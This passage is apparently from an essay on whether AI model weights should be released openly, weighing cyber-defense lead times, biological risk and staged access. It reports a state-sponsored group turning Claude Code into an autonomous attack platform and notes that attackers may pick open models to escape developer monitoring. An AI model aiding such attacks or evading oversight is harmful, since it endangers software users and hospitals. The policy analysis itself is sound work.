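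Filtering is likely to be less useful against cyberattacks. A model needs to understand security flaws to write secure software, so a developer would have trouble removing the first skill without harming the second. Moonshot tried to weaken Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills, but anyone who downloads the model can try to restore them.

### What defenders gain

Defenders and attackers both have to find a software flaw before they can fix or exploit it. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity. Some of the flaws were about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026).

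Closed models have given some defenders even more help. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* describes how Firefox's developers fixed 22 security flaws found with Claude Opus 4.6, then 271 in one later release that were found with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Organizations in Anthropic's limited release of Mythos found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. But Anthropic chose those organizations, whereas an open model is also available to a small software project, a poor country's hospital or a government that American companies will not serve.

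Closing every open model would not take AI away from attackers. Anthropic, whose Claude models are closed, has reported that a state-sponsored group turned its Claude Code service into a largely autonomous attack platform. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* adds that Anthropic can see only the misuse of its own models, and that the most sophisticated attackers may choose open ones to avoid being watched. Known cases of misuse are a poor guide to whether open or closed models are more dangerous, because developers of closed models can find and report misuse that would go unseen on an attacker's own computers.

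An attacker can also let an AI agent fail thousands of times, but a defender has to be more careful because a defensive agent can do harm by shutting down the wrong hospital computer. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* explains that defenders can't use AI the way attackers can, though they can still do a lot with it. David Chismon, one of the agency's technical leaders, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because autonomous defenses are not yet reliable enough.

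### Are repairs fast enough?

Open models are six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, so defenders who can use those closed models have about that long to find and fix flaws before anyone can download a model that is equally good at finding them. Sometimes they have less time, as with the roughly five months between Mythos and GLM-5.3.

A few months seem to be enough to find and fix a great many flaws. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that, according to Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, the project behind Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand in October. It also reports that experts had not yet seen attackers exploit flaws at a similarly increased rate. The later rise in AI-assisted attacks is consistent with this, because those attackers mostly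 rely on old, familiar weaknesses.

The Firefox experiment shows why fixing flaws is not enough. Mozilla had one of the best head starts of any organization, yet an open model still broke into six versions of its browser months later. Attackers can use each published fix to work out where to look. Firefox and Chrome now update every week. If a fix became public just after one update and an attacker needed two days to exploit the flaw, users could be exposed for five days, and longer if they put off installing the next update. Ament and colleagues suggest keeping fixes private until they are ready to be released to users.

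Most organizations fix security flaws much more slowly than browser developers do. They have to find out which of their systems a fix affects, check that it doesn't break anything, and install it everywhere. A hospital that leaves an old server unpatched for years gets no benefit from a six-month lag between closed and open models.

Improvements in closed models also shorten the time available. On December 1 the NCSC reported that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, a test with no deliberately planted flaws. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* gives this as a reason for every organization to reassess its risk. The agency advises connecting fewer systems to the internet and installing fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. If those two models are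 ahead of open ones by the usual six to seven months, anyone might be able to download a similar model by the middle of 2027.

### Biological harm

A company can send a software fix to hundreds of millions of computers in a day. Protecting the same number of people against a new disease takes much longer, even when scientists know what to do. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes Covid-19 on January 11, 2020. Britain authorized the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine 326 days later, which was very fast for a new vaccine, but most of the world's people waited much longer for a dose. Governments and vaccine developers now hope to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a threat.

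A lag of six months would therefore help much less against an AI that made biological weapons easier to build. Some defenses, such as the cleaner indoor air that Buterin recommends, would work against many diseases, but people would have to put them in place in advance. A mistake could also do far more damage, because an infectious disease keeps spreading, whereas most cyberattacks end when someone disconnects or repairs the affected computers.

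Attackers face more obstacles in biology too, because they need materials, equipment and practical skill. Models have been better at answering questions than at making up for a lack of experience. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% on the *Virology Capabilities Test*, a set of difficult questions about laboratory problems, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas.

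In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) then tested how much models helped 153 beginners with real laboratory work. Of those who could use AI, 5.2% completed the main set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The difference was not statistically significant, and the AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. So few people finished that the trial could have missed a real effect, and the models are now more than a year out of date. The result makes it less likely that open models of that period were a serious biological danger, but it is weak evidence about AGI.

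Cybersecurity is a poor guide to how open biological AI should be. Software developers can learn from attacks and repair the damage, but nobody should rely on learning that way from an engineered epidemic. Developers could still publish general-purpose models if they filtered the most dangerous biology out of the training data, which would give people most of the benefits.

### Who should get access, and when

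Access to AI can be wide without including the weights.

| Form of access | Check on concentrated power | Risk of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| One closed developer | Weakest | Lowest from outsiders, though insiders could do the most harm |
| Several closed developers | Stronger, unless one government commands them all | Higher, but each can ban attackers |
| Several closed developers, with auditors and guaranteed access for courts, legislatures and allies | Stronger still | A little higher, since more people could leak secrets or misuse the AI |
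| Weights published after a delay | Permanent, but late | Depends on what defenders do with the delay |
| Weights published immediately | Earliest for the public, though chips still limit its use | Highest |

Several closed developers with similar abilities would offer the best trade-off between preventing exclusive access and limiting risk. They could compete with one another and still refuse to serve attackers. But they would keep the race going, which is Bostrom's main objection, and if they were all in the same country, a president might take control of them all. Spreading them over two or three countries would make such a takeover harder, but countries that fear one another tend to race more intensely than companies do.

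Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing the most capable AI with several independent groups so that no small group has it alone. A legislature could, for example, use the same model as the president to examine a new surveillance program, with enough computing power reserved for it to keep up with the president. This does not require releasing the weights to the public. The law would have to guarantee access, because a company or president planning a coup would otherwise cut it off first.

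Staged release gives defenders access before the general public. Anthropic and OpenAI require organizations to register before using their best models for finding and exploiting security flaws. Z.ai applied the same idea for a shorter time by delaying the release of GLM-5.3's weights. The delay lasted two weeks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two weeks is long enough for security partners to find some flaws, but not for most organizations to repair them.

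One country cannot set the release schedule for everyone. Lawfare observes that open models are now useful enough for hacking that restrictions on closed American models lose much of their effect if a similar Chinese model is free to download. A longer delay before release would work only if the leading open developers, most of them Chinese, also accepted it. They might accept it for their own protection, since Chinese companies and hospitals also run vulnerable software.

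The length of the delay should depend on the danger. For a model that could help hackers, a few months would be worthwhile if software developers and large organizations used the time to fix security flaws. For a model that could help a beginner cause an epidemic, even a year might be too short, and the developer should keep the weights private until better defenses exist or the developer can reliably remove that ability from the model. Open models that add little to what attackers can already do need no delay.

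Delaying the public release of an AGI's weights would give defenders time, but it would also give the developer months of exclusive access, when a coup might be easiest. To guard against this, outside auditors would have to work inside the company from the start of training, and courts, legislatures and rival developers would need access to comparable AI well before the public got the weights. The developer should not decide alone when the delay ends, because the people best placed to abuse exclusive access could also prolong it.
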